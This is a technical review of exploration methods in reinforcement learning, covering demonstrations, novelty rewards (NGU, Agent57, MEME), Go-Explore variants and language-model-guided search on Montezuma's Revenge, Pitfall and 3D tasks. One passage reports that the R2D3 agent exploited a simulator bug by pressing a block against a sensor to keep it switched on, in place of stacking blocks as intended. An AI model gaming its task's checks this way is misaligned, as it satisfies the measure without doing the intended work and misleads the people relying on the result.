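In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) gave their agent examples of actions. The agent learns a value function from a replay buffer, which stores the state, action, reward and next state for each past step. They filled a second buffer with five expert playthroughs of each of the two games and drew a quarter of every training batch from it. The agent can therefore learn from the expert picking up the key before it has found the key itself, and value spreads back along the expert's path to earlier states. They also raised the discount factor from the usual 0.99 to 0.999, so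 a key 300 steps away keeps about 74% of its value instead of 5%.

An additional loss trained the network to prefer the expert's actions in the best of the five games. Removing that loss made little difference in tests that included Montezuma's Revenge, but removing the demonstrations entirely led to much lower scores on games with sparse rewards. The recorded experience of reaching rewards seems to have mattered more than the additional loss.

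The agent averaged 29,384 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where the expert's five games scored between 32,300 and 34,900. On Pitfall it averaged only 3,997, although the expert's scores ranged from 3,662 to 47,821. As with Salimans and Chen's failure on Pitfall, the agent had a good route in its training data but did not learn to perform it.

| Method | What the demonstration supplies | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
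|---|---|---|---|
| Backward algorithm, one human game | Start states and a score to match | 74,500 | No successful training |
| Checkpoints from a YouTube video | A reward signal | 58,175 | 76,813 |
| Expert games in the replay buffer | Example actions and their rewards | 29,384 | 3,997 |

None of these scores was measured with sticky actions, so they aren't directly comparable to Go-Explore's. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues wrote that Go-Explore outperformed earlier work that used human demonstrations. On Pitfall, the YouTube agent had a higher average score than Go-Explore's networks did at the time, but it had played under easier conditions. Go-Explore's later networks beat it even with sticky actions.

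### Rooms that change every time

In a fixed game, a network may have learned only to track one recorded path. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) removed that possibility in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* by using tasks whose colours, shapes and positions change in every episode. An agent that repeats a demonstrator's actions makes almost no progress on them. Their agent, R2D3, also mixes demonstrations into its training batches, and it has a memory that carries information from one step to the next. They tested it only on eight new tasks in a simulated 3D world, so it has no score on either Atari game.

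In one task, Baseball, the agent has to find a bat, knock a ball off a stand, carry the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and walk through to a large apple. Three people recorded 100 demonstrations of each of the eight tasks. R2D3 learned six of the tasks and outscored the average human demonstrator on four. A network trained only to copy the demonstrations learned none. An otherwise identical agent without demonstrations never received a positive reward in at least 10 billion steps of training on each task.

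R2D3 performed best when demonstrations made up a very small but nonzero share of each batch. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations mainly guide the agent's own exploration. In a task that involves pushing a block onto a sensor, R2D3 was already moving blocks after 5 billion steps, long before it could solve the task reliably, while the agent without demonstrations wandered about the room. In Baseball, R2D3 learned to pick up and raise the bat before it had earned any reward for doing so.

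### What was left for the network to find

All these systems got the order of the subgoals from outside the network. In both the backward algorithm and the YouTube checkpoint method, a person had already found the route. With the backward algorithm, the agent never has to infer that a key matters because of a door several rooms away. By the time it starts at the key, it has already practised opening the door and collecting the rewards beyond it. With YouTube checkpoints, the next place to go is always a few frames ahead in the video.

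*ReSkill* (November 2026), a robotics experiment, separates this contribution more cleanly than the Atari work does. In it, an AI agent develops control programs for a robot arm. For some candidate programs, the agent could read one demonstration during development and extract the order of the stages and the places to put things. The finished program never reads the demonstration. On two tasks with many stages, the first success came after 0.7 and 1.5 hours, compared with 3.6 hours on each task without a demonstration. The demonstration did not speed up two simple stacking tasks, and the best final results were similar with and without it on all four tasks. This is consistent with a demonstration mostly sparing the agent the search for an order of steps. However, the tasks are much easier than Montezuma's Revenge, where agents without help may never find the first step.

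Still, the networks had to learn actions that worked from states near the demonstrated route as well as on it. Salimans and Chen's agent acted at a different frame rate from the demonstration and chose its actions slightly randomly, so it almost never reached exactly the same states as the demonstrator. The poor results on Pitfall show that this learning can fail even when the route is known.

Some agents also found things that their demonstrators had not. Salimans and Chen's agent collected extra diamonds in Montezuma's Revenge and continued by a different path using a key that reappears after enough time. Salimans and Chen hadn't known that the key came back. In its best game of Montezuma's Revenge, Pohlen and colleagues' agent matched the expert's best score in less time. R2D3 was trained on a task that calls for stacking two blocks so that one stays in contact with a sensor on the wall.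 All the demonstrators stacked the blocks, but R2D3 learned to press a block against the sensor in a precise way that triggered a bug and left the sensor switched on.

These discoveries show that the agents do more than imitate. They are much weaker evidence of planning, because trial and error during training can explain them, as it partly explains how Go-Explore's networks outscored their routes. Over 50 billion frames, some episodes would have brought Joe past the key's position after it had reappeared, and PPO would have reinforced picking it up if that led to more points, so the agent did not need to foresee that the key would return. Similarly, an agent that handles blocks near a sensor for billions of steps will sometimes press one against it at an odd angle, opening a door that leads to a reward.

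R2D3's changing rooms are harder to explain this way, since no stored list of moves could solve them. But in the Baseball task the steps come in the same order every time, and a network can learn "if the bat is in view, go to it" without comparing alternatives. Drawbridge comes closer to requiring a plan, because the agent has to choose the path with the most reward through a branching network of platforms, with only one key object on each. R2D3 outscored the average demonstrator there too, but it could have done so either by comparing paths or by learning to head for whatever apples it could see.

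### World models written by language models

In recent work on Montezuma's Revenge, language models have supplied some of the advance knowledge. In *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a world model, a program that predicts what the game will do next. This program consists of many smaller ones, whose weighted predictions are multiplied together. The method can build such a model from just a few observations. A separate planning agent then uses the model to choose actions, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that the approach carried over to unseen levels of Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The search over actions happens in that planner while the game is running, not in the weights of a network trained on the game.

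*Mind-Studio* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. A language model receives selected informative moments from play and writes a simulator of the game in Python. The system tests each candidate simulator on recorded steps that the language model has not seen and keeps the most accurate one. A language model then plans by using the simulator to look ahead before it makes a move in the real game. The model that writes the simulator gets no extra training for the task.

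The language model can also receive a file of written hints, with background on the game and descriptions of its goals. For Montezuma's Revenge, the hints include the coordinates of the maze walls. They provide some of the same help as a demonstration. This help may be important, because UCT had perfect predictions from the emulator and still scored nothing.

Unlike the agents trained from demonstrations, the system in *Mind-Studio* explicitly looks ahead during play. A neural network acts as the planner in this search and uses an external simulator. The researchers built the loop that connects the two, and reinforcement learning on the game did not produce this arrangement.

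## The view that the network learns to explore: Never Give Up and Agent57

Never Give Up and Agent57 play every game from the beginning, without reloading saved states or seeing demonstrations. Apart from some random button presses, a trained network chooses every action, both during training and in the final test. If such an agent reaches a treasure many screens from the start, the obvious explanation is that the network has learned to explore. These agents are therefore the best evidence for the second view, that the parts outside the network only direct an ability it already has.

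DeepMind published both agents in 2020, in papers led by Adrià Puigdomènech Badia. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) described a new kind of intrinsic reward and an agent, NGU, that learns to collect it. Agent57 is an improved version of NGU.

### A novelty reward that does not run out

NGU trains on the sum rᵉ + βrⁱ, where rᵉ is the game's reward, rⁱ is a reward for novelty, and β sets how much novelty counts. Earlier novelty rewards faded as places became familiar, which could cause the detachment described in the Go-Explore paper. NGU addresses this by measuring novelty both within the current episode and over all of training.

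For the current episode, the system keeps an episodic memory, a list of the states visited since the game began, and empties it when a new game starts. At each step it finds the stored states nearest to the current one (ten of them on Atari) and pays

r_episodic = 1 / (√(Σ K) + c), with K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε)

Here d is the distance from the current state to a stored one, d_m² is a running average of such squared distances, and c and ε are small constants. K is 1 for an identical state and close to 0 for a distant one, so the sum is a rough count of earlier visits. With c and ε both at 0.001, a state whose ten nearest neighbours all lie at the average distance earns a reward of about 10, while a state identical to ten stored ones earns about 0.3. The agent therefore soon earns little by walking in circles, but in the next game every place earns the full reward again, even one the agent has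 passed thousands of times.

If NGU compared raw pictures this way, an agent in a busy city could stand on a street corner and collect novelty rewards from each new crowd of pedestrians. NGU instead compares summaries of the pictures, produced by a separate embedding network that is trained to predict which action the agent took between two consecutive frames. Anything the agent cannot influence doesn't help with that prediction, so the summaries tend to leave it out.

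Novelty over the whole of training comes from Random Network Distillation, or RND. One network with fixed random weights turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a second network trains to predict those numbers. The second network predicts well on frames like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures how new a frame is. NGU converts the error into a multiplier, α = 1 + (error − mean error) / standard deviation, and sets

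rⁱ = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), L), with L = 5

If the error is two standard deviations above average, the episodic reward triples, and at four or more it is multiplied by five. If the error is average or lower, the episodic reward is unchanged, so a familiar place still earns it, but without the increase.

### One network for many policies

Because this reward never fades, an agent trained on it alone would never stop exploring. NGU instead trains a single network on 32 mixes of score and novelty. Each mix scales the novelty reward by a factor β, which ranges from 0, where only the game's score counts, to 0.3. The network receives the current mix as an input, so the same weights produce 32 policies. The network is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next, and it also receives the previous action, game reward and novelty reward.

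The best evidence that such a network can learn to explore in general, and not just follow one path, comes from a toy problem called Random Disco Maze. Every episode puts the agent in a new maze of 21 by 21 squares, so a memorized route is useless. The walls change colour at every step, and stepping into one ends the episode. The only reward is for novelty. A version of NGU with a single exploratory policy learned to explore any maze of this kind. It followed each branch as far as it could and then backtracked, often for a few dozen steps, to reach somewhere it had not been. Badia and colleagues compare this to depth-first search. Two other agents, one with RND alone and one with an untrained embedding network, learned to avoid the walls but did not explore, because moving back and forth between two squares produced new colours every time.

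After training for 35 billion frames per Atari game, NGU averaged about 10,400 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 8,400 on Pitfall. No earlier agent had averaged above zero on Pitfall without demonstrations, hand-made features or saved states. R2D2, the DeepMind agent on which NGU builds, scored 2,300 on Montezuma's Revenge and slightly below zero on Pitfall when it trained with the same learning rule but no novelty reward. In Pitfall, NGU visited an average of 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 before it received any points, which an agent that learns from the score alone would have no reason to do.

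NGU also earned points when it trained without the game's score. It averaged 3,400 on Montezuma's Revenge and 600 on Pitfall, presumably because keys and treasures lay on the way to new places.

### What Agent57 changed

NGU did badly on several games that R2D2 plays well, and it gathered the same amount of experience with each of its policies, regardless of how useful each one was. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tried to fix both problems.

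They first split the value function in two:

Q = Qᵉ + βQⁱ

Agent57 uses one network to estimate future score (Qᵉ) and another with the same architecture to estimate future novelty (Qⁱ). The Agent57 paper tests this separation in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares, where picking up a coin earns a point and ends the episode. To maximize its score, an agent should go straight to the coin. To maximize novelty, it should avoid the coin and visit every other square. NGU's single network had trouble learning to go straight to the coin as the weight on novelty grew, and the separate networks did much better.

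Each of the 32 policies also has its own discount factor γ, and Agent57 raised the highest from 0.997 to 0.9999. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its value at a γ of 0.99, which the most exploratory policy uses, and 90% at 0.9999.

The last major addition is the meta-controller, which picks one of the 32 pairs of β and γ at the start of each episode. It is a bandit, an algorithm that chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it has to discover. The network plays the whole episode with the chosen pair, and the bandit then records the total game score, without discounting and without the novelty reward. During training it chooses at random half the time. Otherwise it picks the pair with the highest value of

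(average score with this pair) + √(1/N)

where N is how often it has chosen the pair. Both terms cover only a sliding window of recent episodes, 160 in the main experiments, because the network keeps changing and old scores become misleading.

The formula does little to guide the bandit through the hardest part of these games, which is finding the first reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, every pair averages zero until some policy finds the first key, so the averages give no basis for choosing between pairs. In Pitfall, they could even favour the wrong pairs, because standing still scores 0 and exploring usually loses points at first. The second term is never more than one point, so it mostly breaks ties. Until a policy finds a reward, the half of the choices made at random probably matters more than the half made by the formula.

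### Inside and outside the weights

A separate worker, the evaluator, copies the latest weights every five episodes and measures Agent57's score while training continues. Much of the machinery outside the network also runs during these test games.

| Component | Location | During test games |
|---|---|---|
| Score network and novelty network | Inside the weights that choose actions | Both run, though the novelty network has no effect on the choice when β = 0 |
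| Recurrent memory | Inside, in the activations | Runs, starting from zero in each episode |
| Embedding network and RND | Outside the acting networks, in separately trained weights | Run, to compute the novelty reward |
| Episodic memory | Outside | Runs, starting empty in each episode |
| Meta-controller | Outside | Supplies the pair with the best recent average |
| Replay buffer and learning algorithm | Outside | Take no part in choosing actions, and learn nothing from the test games |

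Unlike a finished Go-Explore network, which receives only the screen, Agent57's networks also receive a measure of how new the last state was, supplied at each step by a memory outside the networks. They receive this input even when β is 0 and novelty adds nothing to the policy's reward.

### Five bits per episode

The meta-controller is the part that most resembles a planner above the network, but it gives the network very little information. It makes one choice among 32 options per episode, which carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits. That is barely more than the log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits needed to specify one of the 18 Atari actions, and an episode can last 30 minutes, or 27,000 actions.

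Five bits are also too few for a much coarser description of a route, since listing an arbitrary sequence of left and right turns for 14 screens takes 14 bits. The meta-controller could still select a long route with a short code, but only if something else stored the route, and in Agent57 that would have to be the network. Its choice conveys at most 5 bits, and only when all 32 options are equally likely. In test games the meta-controller picks whichever pair has the best record, so it may choose the same one for many episodes in a row and convey almost nothing.

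A choice can have a large effect even if it carries little information. Skiing gives its reward only at the end, with a penalty for each missed gate, so a policy with a low discount factor hardly learns from its mistakes. Agent57's meta-controller soon settled on a high discount factor for this game. That choice determined how much a distant penalty counted in training, and the network learned how to steer through the gates.

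### Results and ablations

Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 of the 57 games within 5 billion frames. It passed the baseline on the last game, Skiing, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. It averaged 9,352 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 18,756 on Pitfall. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans its moves by searching ahead in a learned model of the game, scored 0 on both. Agent57's scores are favourable figures because Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged six training runs and reported the peak of that average during training.

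To see which parts were responsible, they also tested agents with some of them missing.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 with meta-controller, no novelty reward | 3,000 | 0 |
| NGU, trained again | 19,094 | 15,334 |
| NGU with meta-controller | 7,620 | 2,980 |
| NGU with separate networks | 11,540 | 15,195 |
| Agent57 (NGU with both) | 9,352 | 18,756 |

The runs vary too much to rank the last four rows. On Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the standard deviation for the retrained NGU is 12,628. But the agent with a meta-controller and no novelty reward found nothing in Pitfall, and NGU with separate networks did well on both games without a meta-controller. The exploration must have come from the novelty reward and the networks that trained on it.

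Adding the meta-controller to R2D2 raised its average capped human-normalized score on ten hard games by close to 20 points. This score is capped at 100% for human level and floored at 0% for random play, so 20 points is equivalent to two of the ten games going from random play to human level. This version of R2D2 had no novelty reward, and its policies differed only in their discount factors. The gain therefore came from choosing how much distant rewards should count, not from choosing how much to explore. Adding the meta-controller to NGU with separate networks brought a smaller gain.

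Agent57 played without sticky actions, so its scores are not directly comparable to Go-Explore's 43,791 and 6,954. But it was not playing back a recording. The evaluator replaces about 1% of the agent's actions with random ones, a rate at which Salimans and Chen's network lost most of its score. Agent57 had trained with random actions, at rates of up to 40% in some copies of the game, while their network had not trained under the harder test conditions.

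### Exploring or following a signal

One objection is that the episodic memory, not the network, keeps track of where the agent has been. The memory produces a new number at every step, so it could pass thousands of bits to the network over an episode, and the 5-bit argument does not rule this out. The network may have learned only to go wherever the number stays high.

The number can't fully explain how the agent explores, because it describes only the state the agent has just reached, not what lies behind the next door. To choose well, the network has to use its own weights to estimate which action will lead to more novelty later. In the mazes, for example, backing out of a dead end takes dozens of steps through squares that give little reward, and an agent that followed only the latest number would have no reason to keep going.

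Still, a simple rule may be enough to produce this behaviour. A person who keeps one hand on the wall of a maze without loops will also follow every branch to its end and back out, without keeping track of what remains unexplored. NGU's network receives the whole maze and its own previous action as input, which is enough to apply a rule of this kind. The network did learn a way of exploring that works in new mazes, which supports the second view, but its behaviour doesn't show whether it compares possible routes.

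Another experiment by Badia and colleagues shows how much the outside memory can matter. Each level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors. Opening a door earns 300 points and uses up a key, but the player has to save two keys for the doors before the final room. The researchers replaced the learned summaries with hand-made ones that included the number of keys held, and emptied the episodic memory only after every third episode. The agent then tried a different combination of keys and doors in each of the three episodes, averaging 14,660 points in the first and 34,040 in the third. The network was essentially the same in all three, so the change most likely came from the contents of the memory, which affected the network through the novelty reward. With the learned summaries, the agent did not vary its choices in this way.

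So the memory recorded what the agent had tried, and the network found something else to do. Designers also strongly influenced which places counted as new. Removing RND cut NGU's average score on Montezuma's Revenge from 10,400 to 3,000. On Pitfall, removing it from the single-policy version raised the average score from 9,400 to 15,200. Badia and colleagues suggest that many of Pitfall's rooms look too similar to earn much RND reward, that the on-screen timer creates false novelty, and that agents trained with RND tend to linger near danger.

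An agent can collect novelty perfectly and still miss useful information. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off the display. Play leaves that question open but keeps the display showing digits and colours, from which the agent learns nothing because they follow a known rule. Under a reward equal to one over the square root of a count, much like NGU's episodic reward, every optimal policy over 64 steps or more chooses play. NGU's embedding network would not obviously solve this, because the digits respond to the buttons. The paper proves which choice is optimal under the reward, but doesn't claim that agents trained on it will always behave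 this way. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, by contrast, an agent that goes to new rooms usually also finds out where the points are.

NGU's published scores come from the policy with β = 0, which trained to maximize points alone. When the researchers switched the same network to its most exploratory policy, the average score on Pitfall fell from 7,800 to 1,300. Policies with a higher β did much of the exploring during training, and the β = 0 policy benefited through the shared weights. This resembles Go-Explore's division between finding a route and learning to perform it, except that in NGU trained policies found the route. On Montezuma's Revenge, however, the same switch raised the average from 10,400 to 16,800. Scores above about 16,000 require reaching the second level, and Badia and colleagues explain that this means passing up rewards that are closer at hand.

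The training algorithm was also part of this search. Whenever an exploratory policy reached somewhere new, the algorithm adjusted the weights, and the adjusted policy could get there more often and go further. A direct test of how much the finished network can do by itself would be to replace its novelty input with a constant and see whether it still explores. The ablations in the two papers don't include this test.

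### MEME and later agents

Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, rebuilt Agent57 to learn from far less experience. Their agent, MEME, passed the human baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. Much of the gain came from spreading new information through the value estimates faster while blocking updates that would make training unstable. MEME also trains each of its policies on the experience collected by all of them. After a billion frames, it averaged 12,437 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 46,735 on Pitfall, compared with 200 and 274 for Agent57.

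MEME's meta-controller chooses among 16 policies, so it conveys at most 4 bits per episode. If anything, the network became more dependent on outside signals. It receives the total novelty reward, the episodic and RND parts of that reward separately, and the embedding network's summary, and the system still computes the novelty reward during test games.

MEME also provides the comparison that Agent57 lacked. With sticky actions in both training and testing, it passed the human baseline on all 57 games after 505 million frames. At a billion frames it averaged 9,429 on Montezuma's Revenge, well below Go-Explore, and 7,821 on Pitfall, slightly above it. But the Pitfall average is unreliable. Kapturowski and colleagues report it with a spread of ±16,816 over five runs, and if that is a standard deviation, one run must have scored around 38,000 and the other four almost nothing. Learned exploration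 can evidently succeed with sticky actions, but in Pitfall it usually didn't within a billion frames.

NGU's method also needs a great deal of experience. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) introduces an agent that earns intrinsic reward for learning progress. That agent began to score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND. A reimplementation of NGU found no reward in 50 million steps, though that is less than 1% of the training the original received.

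*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) raises doubts about how general the learned exploration is. Agents trained on a novelty reward in Game Boy games often learned a single interesting path, such as one leading to a new map. This fits the worry that an agent in a fixed game learns one way to somewhere new. In Random Disco Maze, by contrast, the layout changed every time, so NGU had to learn something more general. To find a wider range of behaviour from the same starting point in the Game Boy games, the researchers ran several generations of training in sequence, each with many different settings. Much of the search therefore took place across training runs, outside any one network.

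A novelty reward also helps little if an agent almost never succeeds. *Venture* (2026), a robotics experiment unrelated to the Atari game of the same name, trained a robot policy with and without such a reward. On 65 tasks that the policy could not do at the start, it succeeded in 3 of 1,156 training episodes with the reward and 5 of 1,106 without it.

*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) takes a newer approach, training the agent's memory as well as its policy. The agent explores software through its graphical interface and earns a reward when an action causes the software to run code that no earlier action had reached. Unlike NGU's episodic reward, the agent earns this one only once for each discovery, even across episodes. Because the reward trains both memory and policy, the agent can learn to do some of the bookkeeping itself, though a program outside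 the agent still keeps the official record of which code has run.

The most serious recent challenge to the second view is *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), in which Mhammedi and Cohan argue that training a policy to seek novelty is an inefficient way to explore, because the reward keeps changing and the policy has to keep adjusting. Their method still uses RND to measure how unfamiliar a state is, but it explores without a trained policy. It runs a group of game copies, 32 in some experiments, and takes short bursts of random actions in each. When a copy loses a life, the program resets it to the state of the copy with the highest score. If several copies are tied for the highest score, it uses the least familiar of their states. If all the copies fail together, it moves them back to earlier states to try another way. The backward algorithm then trains a network on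 the routes found.

This search needed about a tenth of the experience that standard novelty-seeking agents use, and the finished networks set the best scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall among methods without game-specific knowledge. It relies on saved states, an advantage that NGU and Agent57 lack. But it beat both games using the same RND signal as NGU, and it explored with random button presses, whereas NGU uses a trained explorer.

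## The view that network and archive plan together: Go-Explore with a learned policy

Mhammedi and Cohan's search and the original Go-Explore both return to a promising place by reloading a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues also built policy-based Go-Explore, which keeps the archive but replaces reloading with a trained network that plays from the start of the game to each place, with sticky actions on throughout.

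This version is the best case for the view that network and archive plan together. The archive holds destinations and routes but can't act on them, so the network chooses the actions that lead to the destinations it is given. Similarly, a rally co-driver reads out the next bend from prepared notes while the driver steers, and together they get the car round the course. On this view, the planner in Go-Explore is the whole system while it runs, and it is a mistake to ask which part plans.

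### One cell at a time

The network is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the screen and a target as input and returns a probability for each action. The targets are hand-made cells, much like those in the version that reloads states, with each room divided into 9 by 9 squares.

The simplest design would give the network its final destination and leave it to find the way. This worked poorly in preliminary experiments, presumably because goal-conditioned policies tend to fail when the goal is far away. The system therefore breaks each trip into short stages:

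1. It selects a cell from the archive, with better odds for cells where agents have spent fewer steps.
2. It looks up the best recorded route to that cell and turns it into a list of cells, leaving out immediate repeats.
3. It gives the network the first cell on the list as a target. The target counts as reached if the agent enters that cell or any of the nine after it. The network then earns a reward of 1, and the next target is the cell after the one the agent entered.
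4. When the agent enters the last cell, the network earns a reward of 3 and starts to explore.

The window of ten cells helps when a sticky action carries Joe past a target. It gives the agent no incentive to take shortcuts, since skipping five cells to reach the sixth earns one point instead of six.

The network also receives the game's rewards, but the system clips them to between −2 and 2, so a Pitfall treasure worth 4,000 points counts for 2. That is less than the reward for reaching the end of a route. The discount factor is only 0.99, so distant rewards count for little. This training does little to teach the network to head for a distant treasure without a route to follow. The archive compensates by keeping the highest-scoring routes, however long they are.

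If each cell has eight neighbours, specifying the next one takes 3 bits. By this rough count, a 100-cell route gives Go-Explore's network about 300 bits from outside, whereas Agent57's meta-controller supplies at most 5 bits per episode. Go-Explore's network still has to choose every button press, including when to jump and when to wait for a skull to roll past.

The recorded route also affects how randomly the agent acts. If the agent takes longer to reach a target than the route did, the system divides the network's raw action scores by

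1 + (0.01 × extra steps)²

which evens out the probabilities. After 100 extra steps the divisor is 2, and odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of one action shrink to about 32 to 1. After 300 extra steps the divisor is 10, and the odds are only 2 to 1. The agent therefore acts more randomly only when it is stuck. Ecoffet and colleagues think this largely avoids derailment.

### What the scores measure

Policy-based Go-Explore averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion. Both scores are well above the human average, so Go-Explore can beat these games without reloading saved states. The policy-based method also needs no separate robustification phase.

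It is less clear from these scores what the network itself learned. To test it, the researchers send it to the highest-scoring cell in the archive, still giving it the route, and average the results of 100 attempts. A robustified network receives only the screen, but this one also receives a route from the archive, so the test measures both. The scores show that the network can follow a very long route under sticky controls, but not that it could find the points without being told where to go.

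With the same kind of hand-made cells, the version of Go-Explore that reloads states did far better on both games. Reloading saves the frames an agent would otherwise use to return to those states. The tests also differ, because a robustified network can keep collecting points after its route ends, while the policy-based one has a fixed destination.

The exploration step gives the clearest sign that the network contributes something of its own. Each time the agent finishes a return trip, the system chooses with equal probability between taking random actions and letting the network explore. If the network explores, it receives a new target, with no route to it, whenever it reaches the last one or has spent 100 steps trying. The target is an unvisited neighbouring cell 10% of the time, any neighbouring cell 22.5% of the time, and otherwise a cell from the archive.

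Exploring with the learned policy uncovered more than four times as many cells as taking random actions in both games. The two methods did equally well at the start of training, when the network was already receiving targets, so the gain must have come from what the network learned. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that a network has to learn to cross an obstacle only once, while random actions have to cross it by chance every time. The archive did not contain this skill, but a fixed rule still chose the targets, many of which were right next to the agent.

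The network also found new cells on its return trips, about twice as many as random exploration did. If those ratios are right, only about one new cell in seven came from random actions.

The network also learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance more quickly. It therefore often reached the treasure room on its last life, when a bug in the emulator stops the player from advancing to the next level. The researchers avoided the bug by ending each episode at the first death.

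### Taking away the network or the archive

*Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a similar agent, DTSIL, while work on policy-based Go-Explore was under way. Its memory stores the best route to each group of similar states, and a network earns a small reward for each stored state it reaches in roughly the right order. The network receives a sequence of states from the route, rather than a single target, and learns which of them to attend to. In a small maze, it attended most to states several steps ahead.

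Guo and colleagues also tested agents that lacked either the network's flexibility or the stored routes. One agent kept the stored routes but repeated the recorded button presses before exploring, and it did poorly because randomness in the game kept carrying it into hazards. Another used the same learning algorithm as DTSIL, with a novelty bonus based on the player's location but no stored routes. It scored about half as much as DTSIL on Montezuma's Revenge and nothing on Pitfall.

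| Agent | Frames | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus, no stored routes | 3.2 billion | 12,338 | 0 |
| DTSIL | 3.2 billion | 22,616 | 12,446 |
| Policy-based Go-Explore | 10–12 billion | 97,728 | 20,093 |

This is the most direct evidence that success came from the combination, but it comes from three runs per game, and the results depended heavily on whether a run happened to find a large reward.

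In the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that learns from reward alone tends to use its keys on nearby doors for quick points, leaving none for the doors that lead out of the level. DTSIL's memory also stores routes that have earned less reward so far but end somewhere different, and one of these eventually leads to the next level. The agent saves its keys because the memory kept this lower-scoring route, not because the agent foresaw needing them.

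Guo and colleagues report testing DTSIL with sticky actions, but Ecoffet and colleagues write that it was tested without them. After 3.2 billion frames, policy-based Go-Explore was ahead of DTSIL by roughly 18,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 on Pitfall. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that exploring with the policy may explain much of the lead, since DTSIL explores mostly at random once it reaches the end of a route.

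A network can do some of the archive's work. For mazes whose layout changes, Guo and colleagues trained one network to propose a series of locations and another to reach them. After training on 12 layouts, the two networks also did well in some of six new ones. A stored route would have been little use in a new layout because it might run through a wall.

*Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, by Gallouédec and Dellandréa, also moves the design of the cells into a network, replacing them with a learned summary of each observation. Its agent, Latent Go-Explore, returns more often to states whose summaries are unusual. It ranks stored states from rarest to most common and picks the one at rank R with probability (1 − p)^(R−1) × p. With p at 0.001, the Atari setting, the thousand rarest states get about 63% of the picks. The agent then follows the path that led to the chosen state, skipping points whose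 summaries are too close together.

On both Atari games, Latent Go-Explore found slightly more cells than the researchers' version of policy-based Go-Explore, which used shrunken frames. Both methods found far fewer than the full Go-Explore with hand-made cells and reloading. In a simple maze, exploration got much worse when the researchers removed the intermediate targets, the preference for rare states or the random exploration after arrival. So the network still depended on its stored experience, even without hand-designed cells. The method also assumes that every episode begins in the same state, because otherwise an old path may not lead anywhere useful.

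### Routes that no network could follow

In the busy highway example from Ecoffet and colleagues, the archive and the network depend on each other. Suppose the road has six lanes and a robot that dashes into traffic has a 1 in 2 chance of crossing each one. A search that saves its state after every lane needs about twelve dashes to cross the road. But the route it records is nearly useless, because a robot that follows it from the kerb in fresh traffic has a 1 in 64 chance of surviving.

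Policy-based Go-Explore is less likely to fall into this trap because the network has to make the whole trip again each time, in different traffic. Routes that the network cannot repeat rarely lead to further discoveries, so the search is more likely to find the bridge. The system could also record how often the network reaches each cell and keep the bridge route until a shorter one is reliable. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed this safeguard but did not need it for Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. They also suggested that a search with saved states could run many times with different random events and keep the routes that recur.

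Montezuma's Revenge has a small version of the same problem. According to Gallouédec and Dellandréa, the shortest route to the foot of the ladder that leads to the first key is to jump from a ledge, but the fall kills Joe. The safe route uses another ladder and is longer. They argue that if death ends the episode, an agent that always follows the shortest recorded route will probably never reach the key.

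An archive built from saved states can contain a route that worked once, but only repeated attempts by a network show whether it will work again. Whether a recorded route is a usable plan therefore depends on what the network can do. This supports treating the network and archive as one planner more strongly than the scores do.

### Language models that choose where to return

In Go-Explore and its learned-policy variants, a formula chooses which state to revisit. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) gives this choice to a language model (GPT-4 in most experiments) that receives no training on the task. The program shows the model a numbered list of archived states and prompts it to choose the most promising one. The program restores that state, and the model then picks actions one at a time, given a list of those it has already tried there. The model also decides which new states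 to keep.

The researchers replaced each of the model's choices with a simpler rule to see how much that choice mattered. They used three tasks: making 24 from four numbers, placing one object next to another in a grid world, and playing a text game about cooking. The table gives the success rates.

| Change to the system | Game of 24 | Grid world | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84% | 92% |
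| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of state to revisit | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every new state kept | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| All three of these changes | 61% | 4% | 0% |
| No list of actions already tried | 33% | 72% | 72% |

The model's choice of actions mattered most in the two longer tasks, but its choice of what to revisit helped too. In the Game of 24, removing the list of tried actions hurt performance more than making all the model's choices random, so GPT-4 evidently relied on the list for something it did badly alone.

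Lu and colleagues also compared their system with language-model agents that have no archive. It beat the best of them by 36% in the cooking game, and it was the only one to succeed in a game about finding a coin in a maze of rooms. In the coin game, the model kept choosing rooms with untried exits and dropping those it had exhausted, much like a breadth-first search. Some of the system's advantage probably comes from restoring states, since the model doesn't have to walk back to them. The advantage also depends on the model. In the Game of 24, the archive raised Llama-3 400B's success rate from 68%, its best without one, to 98%, but raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's only from 80% to 86%. All these models are now well behind the best, so the size of the benefit may have changed.

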